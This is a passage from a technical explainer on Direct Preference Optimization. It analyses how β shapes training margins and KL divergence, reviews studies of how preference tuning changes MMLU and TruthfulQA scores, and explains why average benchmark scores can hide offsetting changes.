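When β exceeds $2\tau$, the margin at which training stops first rises with β and then falls. Setting the derivative of $m^*$ with respect to β to zero, with $v=\beta/\tau-1$, gives $\ln v=1+1/v$, whose only solution is $v\approx 3.59$, so the margin peaks at $\beta\approx 4.6\,\tau$. Beyond the peak, it declines roughly as $\ln(\beta/\tau)/\beta$. The textbook reading describes this decline well, but it doesn't predict the peak or the dead zone.

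With $\tau=0.0006$, the dead zone ends at $\beta=0.0012$. The formula gives a margin of about 424 nats at $\beta=0.002$, and the margin peaks at about 464 nats at $\beta\approx 0.0028$. It then falls to about 275 nats at $\beta=0.01$ and 51 at $\beta=0.1$.

In this model, these positions depend on the learning rate. Doubling it halves $\tau$, which would move the peak to about 0.0014 and double its height. A value of β that leaves a language model almost unchanged at one learning rate could therefore have a large effect at a higher one.

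### The sweep on Qwen3-4B

Kruzhilov tested the formula at 14 values of β on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, trained on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences published by NVIDIA. All runs used plain gradient descent with the same learning rate and updated only a small set of added weights. The table compares the formula's predictions at $\tau=0.0006$ with the mean preference margin on held-out pairs. It also gives the per-token KL divergence from the reference model, since the total depends on response length.

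| β | Margin from the formula | Mean margin measured | KL per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0 | 16 | 0.04 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 28 | 0.35 |
| 0.002 | 424 | 122 | 0.83 |
| 0.0025 | 461 | 152 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 275 | 75 | 0.54 |
| 0.02 | 174 | 45 | 0.29 |
| 0.075 | 64 | 22 | 0.07 |
| 0.2 | 29 | 15 | 0.02 |

The model's KL divergence from its reference peaked at an intermediate β. Lowering β from $0.002$ to $0.0005$ reduced the divergence from 0.83 to 0.04, whereas the textbook account predicts an increase.

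The measured margins are far below those the formula predicts. Kruzhilov compared only the shape of the curve with the data, multiplying the formula by about 0.35 to get the best fit. There was little reason to expect the heights to agree, because the formula describes training on a single pair until it stops, whereas the measurement averages about 1,900 pairs that the model never trained on.

Even the shapes of the two curves agree only moderately. Between $\beta=0.0025$ and $\beta=0.3$, the formula's prediction falls by a factor of about 22 and the measured mean by a factor of about 12, although the measurement at 0.3 comes from a single run. The model also moved in the dead zone, where the formula predicts no movement. At $\beta=0.001$, it moved further from its reference than it did at $\beta=0.02$.

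The formula doesn't cap the margins of individual pairs either. At $\beta=0.0025$, the top 5% of held-out pairs had margins above 708 nats. One likely reason is that the tolerance differs between pairs, because the same change in the weights moves some margins much more than others.

The position of the peak does not test the theory either, because Kruzhilov chose $\tau$ to match it. A second estimate of $\tau$, from fitting the whole curve, came within 6% of the first, but both used the same sweep. The experiment does show that movement from the reference can rise and then fall as β increases, at least with plain gradient descent.

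Most language-model training uses Adam or a variant of it instead of plain gradient descent. Adam divides each weight's update by a running measure of the size of that weight's past gradients. If a smaller β makes all the gradients ten times smaller, the divisor shrinks by the same factor, so the update stays the same.

The cancellation fails only when the gradients are so small that a constant in the divisor, normally $10^{-8}$, starts to matter. Kruzhilov estimated that this constant halves the first updates at a β of about $7\times10^{-7}$ for Qwen3-4B on the UltraFeedback data and $1.1\times10^{-5}$ for Mamba-2, another small model. Even for Mamba-2, the constant shrinks an update at $\beta=0.1$ by only about 0.01%. In experiments with a variant of Adam, Qwen3-4B stayed near its reference model at $\beta=10^{-6}$ and below, but learned clearly at $\beta=0.001$.

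Adaptive optimisers therefore mask most of β's effect on update size at the values developers normally use, roughly 0.01 to 0.2. These values were also larger than the one at the peak in the sweep with plain gradient descent. In an ordinary DPO run, then, a smaller β usually moves the model further, as in the textbook account. The dead zone matters mainly when training with plain gradient descent or trying extremely small values of β.

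### Why losses at different values of β cannot be compared

The DPO loss depends only on the reward margin, $\beta m$, so comparing losses across values of $\beta$ is misleading in the same way as comparing reward margins. The loss of 0.554 from an earlier example corresponds to a preference margin $m$ of 3 nats at $\beta=0.1$, but 30 nats at $\beta=0.01$.

Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback twice, using half the β and twice the learning rate in one run, and got almost identical losses. The figures are averages over four repetitions with different random seeds, after six passes through the data.

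| | $\beta=0.01$ | $\beta=0.02$ |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| Loss on held-out pairs | 0.521 | 0.522 |
| KL per token | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate | 48.6% | 62.4% |
| IFEval accuracy | 78.2% | 79.8% |

AlpacaEval 2 uses a judge model, here Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, to compare answers to about 800 open-ended requests with those of a reference system. The win rates here are corrected for length. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a required number of words. The run at $\beta=0.01$ moved about three times as far from the reference model by KL divergence as the other run, and its win rate was 14 percentage points lower, although the two runs looked equally good by loss.

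The losses match because the product of β and the learning rate is the same in both runs. In Kruzhilov's stopping model, both runs should then slow down at the same value of $\beta m$, which determines the loss. But the run with half the β needs twice the margin $m$ to reach that value.

Runs do not always match in both loss and KL divergence. On HelpSteer3, two runs with nearly equal losses differed by a factor of about 10 in KL divergence, but this was only one pair, and one of the runs had barely changed the model. On a noisier set of conversations from Anthropic, losses differed by up to 0.03 and KL divergence by a factor of two to three.

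Choosing β by the lowest loss can also favour the run that learned least. In the HelpSteer3 sweep, the mean margin was 122 nats at $\beta=0.002$ and 12 nats at $\beta=0.3$. A single pair with the mean margin would have a loss of 0.58 in the first run and 0.02 in the second, although the second run moved the model only a tenth as far in the direction the raters wanted.

Kruzhilov's remedy is to subtract the starting value from the loss and divide the result by β:

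$$\frac{-\ln\sigma(\beta m)-\ln 2}{\beta}.$$

This doesn't change which model minimises the loss at a given β. The margin starts at zero, and the initial push on it is ½ for every β. The stopping model then predicts a margin proportional to $1/\beta$, with no dead zone or peak. In the UltraFeedback comparison, the new training losses differed by about a factor of two, which is also the difference expected between the margins.

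The change makes training easier to monitor, but there is little evidence that it produces a better model. Kruzhilov ran eight repetitions on HelpSteer3, with learning rates matched so that the updates should be the same size, and found no statistically significant difference from ordinary DPO on AlpacaEval 2 or IFEval. A developer who keeps the ordinary loss can instead compare runs by their preference margins and KL divergence.

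### How much the choice of β matters

Researchers had noticed that DPO was sensitive to β well before Kruzhilov's analysis. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) trained two 7-billion-parameter models on UltraFeedback at five values of β. They measured length-corrected win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2 and ranking accuracy on held-out pairs.

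| β | Win rate, Mistral 7B | Win rate, Tulu 2 7B | Ranking accuracy, Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.6% | 8.5% | 43.5% |
| 0.1 | 14.0% | 9.4% | 49.5% |
| 0.05 | 13.3% | 10.0% | 51.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.1% | 10.5% | 54.4% |
| 0.01 | 16.3% | 7.9% | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.4% | Output degenerated | 70.4% |

The best β was 0.01 for one model and 0.02 for the other, well below the 0.1 that the developers of both families used. Slightly lower values made the answers worse, and at 0.005 Tulu 2 no longer produced usable text.

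Ranking accuracy kept rising as β fell. The paper's text states the reverse, but its figures are clear. The share of pairs with a positive preference margin rose only slightly, from 71.8% at $\beta=0.1$ to 76.6% at $\beta=0.005$. Training moved most pairs in the right direction at every β, but at a small β it moved many more of them far enough to change which response ranked first. The earlier evidence that DPO rarely reverses a wrong ranking therefore depends partly on β.

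Some of this gain may reflect a preference for length rather than quality. Liu and colleagues found that DPO lowered the probability of the token that ends a response more than that of any other common token, and that a smaller β lowered it further. At $\beta=0.01$, Mistral's answers were about 75% longer than before DPO. A model that is less likely to end a response will also give relatively more probability to long responses, which raters often prefer.

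The best value of β also depends on the reference model. When Liu and colleagues replaced the frozen copy of Mistral they had used as the reference with a stronger model from the same family, the best of the values they tried rose from 0.01 to 1, and the win rate reached 20.3%. This makes sense if β penalises departure from the reference, since staying close to a better model limits performance less. But training Tulu 2 with the same stronger reference made it worse than it was before DPO.

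The data matters too. Wu and colleagues trained Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on two versions of Anthropic's conversation data. The first kept the original pairs, whose responses were similar in quality. The second replaced each rejected response with one written by a small Pythia model, so the difference in quality was usually obvious.

On the similar pairs, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 cut one model's win rate from 42% to 33%. On the pairs with obvious differences, a larger β tended to help. Wu and colleagues suggest that a low β makes the model overfit to easy pairs, which contain little useful information. They therefore proposed adjusting β during training:

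$$\beta_{\text{batch}}=\left[1+\alpha\,(\bar M-M_0)\right]\beta_0.$$

Here $\bar M$ is the mean reward margin of the current batch of pairs, $M_0$ is a running average of that margin over earlier batches, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the adjustment. With $\beta_0=0.1$ and $\alpha=0.5$, a batch whose margin is 0.4 above the running average gets a β of 0.12. The paper reports that the method, which also filters out unusual pairs, improved win rates by more than 10% on models of three sizes.

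Win rates are a poor measure of factual knowledge. Najafi and Fyshe (2025), in *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*, also measured average accuracy on ten question-answering and common-sense tasks, including MMLU and ARC-Challenge. They trained four models, ranging from 135 million to 8 billion parameters, at β values of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.5. They compared DPO with their own method, MMPO. MMPO raises the combined probability of both responses in a pair, with more weight on whichever scores higher, and adds a DPO-like term that favours the chosen response.

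Both accuracy and win rate varied more with β under DPO than under MMPO. On the 1-billion-parameter model, DPO's win rate at $\beta=0.01$ fell from about 45% to 12% during training, while at $\beta=0.05$ it reached 51%. These win rates are measured against the same model before DPO, so at 12% the judges preferred the earlier version in the great majority of comparisons.

MMPO is stable across values of β partly because β has little effect in its calculation. The method multiplies the reference model's log-probabilities by β, then rescales the results in each batch to lie between 0 and 1, which largely cancels β.

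Despite its sensitivity, DPO at its best setting averaged 59.2% on the 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 56.4% for MMPO. On the smallest model, MMPO led by 34.4% to 33.1%, but guessing would score about 29% on this mixture of tasks, so that comparison is weak evidence about knowledge.

DPO's win rate and accuracy peaked at different settings. For the 1-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 47.7% at its highest but 43.7% at the settings with the best win rate. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 59.2% and 57.4%. Both β and training length varied, so β alone may not explain these gaps. Still, a developer who tunes DPO for pleasing answers may lose a few points on factual tests. A later section returns to this with a sweep of 13 β values on three 7-billion-parameter models.

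### What β can do to a multiple-choice answer

At the optimum, the answer margin on a test question changes by 1/β times the difference in reward between the correct answer and its strongest rival. The table shows this change for four invented questions. Three of the starting margins come from the earlier example, in which DPO added half a nat to every margin.

| Margin before | Reward difference | Margin at $\beta=1$ | Margin at $\beta=0.1$ | Margin at $\beta=0.01$ |
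|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.15 | +0.05 | −0.10 | +0.35 | +4.85 |
| −2.83 | +0.05 | −2.78 | −2.33 | +2.17 |
| +0.69 | −0.05 | +0.64 | +0.19 | −4.31 |
| −0.15 | 0 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.15 |

At $\beta=1$ the model's answers don't change, and only the third is right. At $\beta=0.1$ it also gets the first question right, where the two leading answers were almost tied. At $\beta=0.01$ it gains the second question but loses the third, because the learned reward favours a wrong answer there and the smaller $\beta$ amplifies that error too. The fourth question stays wrong at every $\beta$ because the learned reward favours neither answer.

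A reward difference of 0.05 corresponds to people preferring one answer about 51% of the time, which could easily be noise in the labels. At $\beta=0.01$, that difference is enough to move an answer by 5 nats. A small β will also amplify irrelevant biases learned from the preference data, such as one toward longer answers. Real training stops short of the optimum, so actual movements would usually be smaller than those in the table.

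An unchanged test score is also hard to interpret without knowing how far the model moved. With plain gradient descent, the score could stay the same because β was so large that the optimum was close to the reference model, or so small that training hardly began. Neither case would show that the preference data contained nothing the model could learn.

β affects how fully a model takes up information from the labels, but the labels still determine which answer gains probability. In the example of Orvania's capital, suppose 90% of raters prefer Mirrat to each of the other three names. At the optimum, Mirrat's probability rises from 25% to 29% at $\beta=10$, to 75% at $\beta=1$ and to almost 100% at $\beta=0.1$.

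## Multiple-choice accuracy before and after preference tuning

Most preference datasets reward helpful, well-written answers, and few of their answer pairs differ over a single clear fact, such as a country's capital. Three recent studies give scores before and after DPO on such data, for 14 training runs on models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The MMLU score changed by at most a point in 11 of the runs, and the TruthfulQA score rose in 13, by up to 10 points. The models may have learned no new facts but become better at avoiding false claims. Other explanations are possible, partly because the two tests convert probabilities into scores differently.

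### Two models trained on UltraFeedback

In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested DPO and several variants on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Both models had already gone through supervised fine-tuning on about 200,000 conversations. The preference data was UltraFeedback, which has about 61,000 pairs of responses from a range of language models.

| Benchmark | Llama before DPO | Llama after | Mistral before DPO | Mistral after |
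|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 63.78 | 63.37 | 59.77 | 57.57 |
| TruthfulQA | 45.24 | 53.46 | 42.86 | 53.14 |
| ARC-Challenge | 56.16 | 61.67 | 54.95 | 57.19 |
| HellaSwag | 61.30 | 64.78 | 61.91 | 64.34 |
| WinoGrande | 76.18 | 77.05 | 76.89 | 78.33 |
| GSM8K | 47.50 | 52.50 | 38.50 | 30.50 |
| Average | 58.40 | 62.10 | 55.80 | 56.80 |

In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, and in WinoGrande it picks which of two words fits a gap in a sentence. Both test common sense more than factual knowledge.

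MMLU has 14,042 test questions, so Llama's loss of 0.41 points is a net loss of about 58 answers, roughly the size of the sampling error. Mistral's loss of 2.20 points is about 309 answers, which is too many to attribute to chance. The preference data alone can't explain that loss. KTO, a relative of DPO that labels each response good or bad instead of comparing pairs, left Mistral's MMLU score at 59.73 after training on the same dataset. So did Pang and colleagues' method, which uses DPO only on pairs with clearly different ratings and then fine-tunes on the chosen responses from the closely rated pairs.

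The GSM8K results are less certain. Every score in the study is a multiple of half a point, which suggests a test on only 200 problems. Mistral's fall would then amount to 16 problems, and each score would have a sampling error of more than 3 points.

The contrast between MMLU and TruthfulQA doesn't depend on the exact training method. Whether it was tuned with DPO or one of five alternatives, Llama scored between 63.11 and 63.95 on MMLU, while its TruthfulQA scores ranged from 53.46 to 59.39.

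### Five preference datasets

In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on the supervised data from Tülu 3, then ran DPO separately on five preference datasets, keeping the training settings fixed. The Tülu and ORPO sets cover many kinds of task, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer focus on helpfulness, and Code-Preference-Pairs contains only programming.

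| Preference data | Llama, MMLU | Llama, TruthfulQA | Qwen, MMLU | Qwen, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 62.30 | 46.84 | 72.41 | 51.64 |
| Tülu | 63.47 | 56.78 | 73.10 | 54.46 |
| ORPO | 62.31 | 52.26 | 73.12 | 53.53 |
| UltraFeedback | 62.53 | 50.26 | 73.32 | 53.95 |
| HelpSteer | 62.04 | 47.43 | 72.38 | 52.27 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 59.96 | 56.15 | 72.82 | 52.10 |

Scores on harder tests of knowledge and reasoning also barely changed. After DPO on the Tülu data, Qwen's score rose from 30.96 to 31.29 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions on which guessing would score 25. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options, its score rose from 43.32 to 43.48. On MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories such as murder mysteries, it fell from 48.15 to 47.16.

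In the same run, DPO changed how Qwen followed instructions and worked through problems much more than it changed its answers to exam questions. Qwen's score on IFEval rose from 68.06 to 78.04, and its score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 36.21 to 43.13. The small changes in its exam scores therefore can't be due to training that hardly affected the model.

Better data produced somewhat larger gains on MMLU. Djuhera and colleagues checked the labels with a separate reward model, and in four of the five datasets its preferences matched only 70% to 80% of them. They combined the best pairs from all five datasets into UltraMix, a mixture of 190,000 pairs. After DPO on UltraMix, Llama scored 64.61 on MMLU and 63.32 on TruthfulQA, and Qwen scored 74.01 and 58.00.

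Llama answered about 320 more MMLU questions correctly after preference tuning, a gain of 2.31 points, so the tuning can clearly improve the score. But nearly one point of that gain came when the researchers added 17,000 mathematics and programming pairs to an earlier version of the mixture, and those pairs are unlikely to have supplied facts for most of MMLU's 57 subjects. The same addition raised Llama's TruthfulQA score by 2.4 points.

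Djuhera and colleagues also tested six other open models whose developers had released the version from before preference tuning. DPO on the Tülu data raised all six models' average scores on 14 benchmarks, by 1.3 to 4.3 points. OLMo 2 7B, for example, rose from 45.04 to 48.27. But these averages include programming, mathematics and instruction following, so they are weak evidence about factual knowledge.

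### Why TruthfulQA moves more than MMLU

This is partly because the questions differ. To answer an MMLU question about anatomy or contract law, a model usually needs a particular fact, and training it to prefer clear, helpful writing won't teach it that fact. For a TruthfulQA question, the model has often read both the truth and the misconception during pretraining, so making the misconception less likely can be enough to improve its score.

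The other reason is the scoring. The usual program for these tests, lm-evaluation-harness, compares the probabilities of the letters A to D on MMLU. On TruthfulQA, the standard leaderboard score uses the text of the answers, and a question can have several true ones. The score for a question is the share of the listed probability that falls on true answers:

$$\text{score}(q)=\frac{\sum_{a\ \text{true}}\pi_\theta(a\mid q)}{\sum_{a\ \text{listed}}\pi_\theta(a\mid q)}.$$

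Scoring by the share of probability on true answers gives partial credit. If that share rises from 0.30 to 0.45, the model's score on the question rises by 0.15, although it still puts more probability on the false answers. The same shift on an MMLU question would not raise the score unless it changed which letter ranked first.

A small shift can therefore have a large effect on TruthfulQA. Before DPO on UltraFeedback, Llama put an average of 45.24% of the listed probability on true answers. If every question started at that average, raising the log-odds of the true answers by 0.33 nats would lift the score to 53.46, which is the full gain that Pang and colleagues report. Real questions start at different levels, so the shift would have to be somewhat larger, but preference margins after DPO are often tens of nats.

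Sharpening alone can also change this score, though it doesn't change accuracy based on the most probable letter. When a question has one true and one false answer, halving the temperature raises a probability of 0.60 on the true answer to 0.69 and lowers a probability of 0.40 to 0.31. The overall effect depends on how many questions start above 0.5 and how many start below it.

The program also scores ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag by the text of the answers, and Llama gained 5.5 and 3.5 points on them in the UltraFeedback run. ARC tests school science facts, so the type of question can't fully explain why it rose while MMLU stayed flat. Text scoring is also closer to what DPO trains. A quick check would be to score MMLU by text and ARC by letters, before and after DPO. If the gains appeared with text scoring but not with letter scoring, they would be weak evidence of a change in knowledge.

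### What could produce the TruthfulQA gain

Suppose a test asks what happens to swallowed chewing gum. The true answer is "It passes through your digestive system", and a false one is "It stays in your stomach for seven years". DPO could make the true answer more likely relative to the false one in several ways.

- **Suppressed falsehoods:** The model already stored the truth, and training made it less likely to repeat the misconception, perhaps because raters had marked down responses with false claims.
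- **Cautious wording:** The model learned to prefer careful statements. Many of TruthfulQA's true answers deny or qualify something ("Nothing happens", "There is no evidence"), while the false ones often make a bold claim.
- **Facts from stronger models:** A better model wrote the chosen responses, and these contained facts that the trained model lacked.

The overlap between TruthfulQA and the UltraFeedback prompts could also explain part of the gain.

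Training a model on its own responses is a good way to test the explanation based on stronger models. In *Adaptive Preference Optimization with Uncertainty-aware Utility Anchor*, Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025) ran DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct using such data. The data's creators had sampled five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt from the model itself and used a reward model to pick the best. The table lists these runs with the four ordinary UltraFeedback runs described above, ordered by starting score.

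| Starting model | Author of the responses | TruthfulQA before | Change in TruthfulQA | Change in MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Other models | 42.86 | +10.28 | −2.20 |
| Llama-3-8B | Other models | 45.24 | +8.22 | −0.41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Other models | 46.84 | +3.42 | +0.23 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | The model itself | 51.56 | +3.94 | +0.82 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Other models | 51.64 | +2.31 | +0.91 |
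| Mistral-7B-Instruct | The model itself | 66.87 | −0.13 | +0.21 |

Llama-3-8B-Instruct gained nearly 4 points without training on responses from a stronger model. Wang and colleagues got a much larger effect with SimPO, a variant of DPO that divides log-probabilities by response length and uses no reference model. It raised TruthfulQA scores by 12.5 points for Llama and 4.6 for Mistral, but both models lost about 20 points on GSM8K.

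The reward model could still have passed on some knowledge. Its choice of one response out of five can convey up to 2.3 bits per prompt, and it may identify a true statement that the language model can't reliably pick out. But that statement had to be among the language model's five samples, so this is closer to retrieval than to learning a new fact.

The gains also tend to be smaller where the starting score was higher. This would make sense if DPO mainly taught a general way of answering, which the two Instruct models had already largely learned from their developers. The pattern is only suggestive, because it comes from six runs across three studies with different settings.

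Djuhera and colleagues' programming data raised Llama's TruthfulQA score by 9.3 points, almost as much as the Tülu data did, even though programming answers rarely cover the common misconceptions that TruthfulQA tests. The same run lowered ARC-Challenge by 9.9 points and HellaSwag by 7.0, so it seems unlikely that the model had become more knowledgeable. Training on code may have made it worse at predicting everyday text, including familiar misconceptions. It may also have taught the model to prefer fuller explanations, since some chosen responses differed from the rejected ones only in having extra commentary. Qwen's TruthfulQA score rose by just 0.5 points with the same data, so the effect isn't general.

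Another result from Wang and colleagues raises doubts about a broad preference for truth. They tested their tuned models on RewardBench 2, where most questions involve picking the best of four responses. On the factuality questions, the Llama model that had gained almost 4 points on TruthfulQA was right 26.9% of the time after DPO, hardly better than guessing, while Gemma-2-9B reached 40.4%. The paper gives no RewardBench 2 scores from before DPO, so we can't tell whether training helped.

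These results make it unlikely that the TruthfulQA gain comes mainly from new facts. The earlier experiment on Llama 2 supports this, since retraining only the final layer recovered most of the chat models' improvement. But none of this evidence shows whether the gain comes from suppressing falsehoods or from cautious wording.

A rewritten test could tell the explanations apart, because they would predict different results on it. For each misconception, a tester would state the truth flatly ("Swallowed gum leaves the body within days") and the falsehood cautiously ("There is some evidence that gum can remain in the stomach for years"). The tester would also record which misconceptions the training pairs mention, as in the comparison of trained and untrained facts.

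| Source of the gain | Original wording, misconception not in the pairs | Rewritten wording |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressed falsehoods | Gain | Gain |
| Cautious wording | Gain | Loss |
| Facts in the chosen responses | No gain | Gain where the pairs cover the misconception |

If more than one explanation is right, as could be the case, the size of each gain would matter more than its direction. The tester should also count how often a true answer ranks first, because the usual score gives partial credit.

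### Entropy and knowledge questions

Won and colleagues offer a more general account of when preference tuning helps with factual questions. They use the rescaled ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to describe what training taught, and measure its entropy, which is higher when the total is spread over more responses.

Learning Orvania's capital is a low-entropy lesson. Training raised the probability of Mirrat from 25% to 98%, and the rescaled ratio has an entropy of 0.12 nats, compared with 1.39 for the four equally likely names at the start. A vast number of different responses fit a lesson such as "be friendly and thorough", so its entropy is high. Won and colleagues expect low-entropy lessons to concentrate probability on responses to which the model already gives high probability, and high-entropy lessons to spread it out. They argue that general preference data mostly teaches high-entropy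 lessons, while factual questions benefit from low-entropy ones.

One experiment compared DPO with a variant called DPO-PG, which raises the probability of the chosen responses while holding down that of the rejected ones, by training Mistral-7B-v0.3 on two sets of general instructions. On the second set, Magpie-G27, the estimated entropy was 324 nats for DPO-PG and between 421 and 651 for DPO at four values of β. DPO-PG did worse on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult open-ended requests, with a win rate of 24.0% against 25.4% to 30.0% for DPO. But it did better across eight question-answering benchmarks, including MMLU, ARC and BoolQ.

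The size of that advantage is unclear, because the paper reports it as a mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 for first place, ½ for second and so on. GSM8K, one of the eight benchmarks, has no listed answers to rank, so the paper is probably ranking the training methods against one another. A method that led every benchmark by a tenth of a point would then get a perfect score.

The experiment also changed the training method while keeping the same preference pairs, so the result doesn't show that datasets with low-entropy lessons teach more facts. DPO-PG may have done better only because it stopped the chosen responses from losing probability.

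The measure is also flawed because high entropy can mean a small change instead of a spreading of probability. If training changes nothing, the ratio is 1 for every response, and its entropy is at its maximum. Suppose a model gives four answers probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, an entropy of 1.28 nats. Lowering the temperature to 0.8 sharpens the distribution, but the entropy of the rescaled ratio is 1.38, higher than the starting value. Won and colleagues give a qualitative argument for linking entropy to sharpening, but this example shows that it fails for mild sharpening.

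Low entropy does not distinguish new knowledge from greater confidence either. Training might raise a model's probability for the correct answer from 70% to 98%, where each of three other answers started at 10%. The entropy of that lesson is 0.51 nats, also well below the starting 0.94, although the model would have picked the same answer before training.

### What a flat MMLU score shows

Llama's MMLU score fell from 63.78 to 63.37 after DPO, so it is very unlikely that DPO taught the model many of the academic facts that MMLU covers. The small drop also suggests that DPO did little damage to the model's ability to select correct answers by letter.

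But a flat score is evidence against better retrieval as well as new knowledge. Suppose, in the earlier formula for storage, access and guessing, that Llama had stored the answers to 60% of the questions and guessed at the rest with a 25% chance of success. A score of 63.78 would mean that it retrieved about 90% of its stored answers. Retrieving 95% would raise the score by more than 3 points, to 67. No such gain appeared, so the result doesn't support the idea that DPO broadly improved access to stored facts. It fits better with sharpening that leaves the top-ranked letter unchanged, or with changes in style that letter scoring misses. Gains and losses on different questions could also have cancelled out.

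The MMLU score is almost useless for detecting new knowledge of facts outside the test. Suppose DPO on UltraFeedback taught Llama 1,000 new facts, and 20 of them let it answer MMLU questions it would otherwise have got wrong. The score would rise by 0.14 points, about a third of its sampling error. A tester would have to write questions from the chosen responses and put them to the model before and after training to find those 1,000 facts.

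## What an average benchmark score can hide

A model can get almost the same score before and after DPO while its answers to many questions change. Suppose its accuracy on a test of 1,000 questions goes from 65.0% to 65.2%. Those two scores are consistent with this table:

| | Right after DPO | Wrong after DPO | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before DPO | 592 | 58 | 650 |
| Wrong before DPO | 60 | 290 | 350 |
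| Total | 652 | 348 | 1,000 |

The model gained 60 questions and lost 58, so its result changed on 118 questions although the net gain was only two. (It may also have switched from one wrong option to another on some of the 290 questions it got wrong both times.)

### Testing for changes that cancel out

With letter scoring, an unchanged model picks the same letters every time, apart from rare rounding effects, so training caused nearly all of these 118 changes. The changes may still have little to do with the preference data, since many of the questions may have been near-ties where any small update could change the answer. A tester can check this by running DPO again with a different random seed. If the second run changes the answers to a largely different set of questions, most of the changes are probably arbitrary.

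McNemar's test is the standard way to compare two sets of right and wrong answers to the same questions. It ignores the questions whose result stayed the same. If gains and losses were equally likely, the changed results would behave like coin tosses. With $b$ gains and $c$ losses, the test computes

$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}=\frac{60-58}{\sqrt{118}}\approx 0.18.$$

Chance alone produces a value beyond ±1.96 about 5% of the time, so 0.18 is no evidence of a net change. The test can't detect gains and losses that cancel out, but a tester can apply it separately to groups of questions chosen in advance, such as the medical and legal halves of a 1,000-question benchmark.

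| Subject | Before | After | Gains | Losses | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.0% | 71.0% | 45 | 15 | 3.87 |
| Law | 65.0% | 59.4% | 15 | 43 | −3.68 |
| Both | 65.0% | 65.2% | 60 | 58 | 0.18 |

The model has become better at the medical questions and worse at the legal ones. If many of the preference pairs were about medicine, those 45 gains would be the first place to look for new facts.

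The statistical significance of a published difference also depends on how many answers switched between right and wrong. Pang and colleagues' Llama model improved its average over six benchmarks but had a net loss of about 58 correct answers on MMLU. By McNemar's test, that loss is significant at the 5% level if no more than about 875 of the 14,042 answers switched. If 2,000 switched, the loss could easily be due to chance. The study reports only total scores, so we can't tell how many did.

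### Chance differences between subjects

Splitting a test into subjects leaves fewer questions in each, so chance has a larger effect on each subject's score. The standard error of an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ questions is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. At 65% accuracy, this is 0.4 percentage points on all 14,042 MMLU questions but 4.8 points on the smallest subjects, which have 100 questions each.

These figures describe how well a score predicts performance on other questions of the same kind. For a change in score on the same questions, the standard error is roughly $\sqrt{b+c}/n$, where $b+c$ is the number of results that change and $n$ is the number of questions. If 12 results change in a subject of 100 questions, the standard error is about 3.5 points.

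Suppose all 57 MMLU subjects had 100 questions, 12 results changed in each, and gains and losses were equally likely. On average, about two subjects would still change by 8 points or more, which is enough to be "significant" at the 5% level, and there would be a 90% chance of at least one such change. A common correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, here 57, and a subject would then pass only if all 12 changes went in the same direction. If a developer looks through all the subjects for the largest gain and reports that DPO improved anatomy by 8 points, the result is very weak evidence of a real improvement.

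OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes an early comparison of GPT-4's scores on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams before and after RLHF. The comparison has both problems, because gains and losses offset each other in the average and the tests are small. The table shows some of the larger changes.

| Exam | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| AP Chemistry | 58.3% | 71.7% |
| AMC 12 (a mathematics competition) | 20.0% | 32.0% |
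| GRE Quantitative | 57.5% | 67.5% |
| SAT Writing | 90.9% | 84.1% |
| AP Calculus BC | 66.7% | 57.8% |
| AP Microeconomics | 90.0% | 76.7% |
| Average of all 28 | 73.7% | 74.0% |

OpenAI concluded from the average scores that this training had not substantially altered the model's capability. But 13 individual scores rose, 15 fell, and the typical change was between 5 and 6 points, so the averages were a poor guide to the change in any one subject, such as microeconomics.

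It would also be hasty to conclude that RLHF taught GPT-4 chemistry. The AP Chemistry test has 60 multiple-choice questions, and the model answered eight more correctly after RLHF. If those eight gains were the only changes, McNemar's exact test gives a 0.8% probability that chance would produce a split at least this uneven. With 12 gains and 4 losses, the probability is about 8%. Both cases would produce the same two scores in OpenAI's table. Because GPT-4 was trained with RLHF, the comparison is only indirect evidence about DPO.

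### Six training methods with similar averages

A recent comparison shows the same problem with written answers. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on versions of UltraFeedback using six methods. These were DPO and its relatives KTO and SimPO; GRPO; PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm most associated with RLHF; and ORPO, which adds a preference term to supervised fine-tuning. A judge model, GPT-5.4-mini, rated the models' answers on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions in eight categories. These are the results for SmolLM3-3B, which its developers had already post-trained.

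| Category | Starting model | DPO | KTO | ORPO | GRPO | PPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 7.30 | 7.10 | 7.20 | 6.85 | 7.60 | 7.55 | 7.20 |
| Reasoning | 5.35 | 5.80 | 4.85 | 5.40 | 5.75 | 6.35 | 4.75 |
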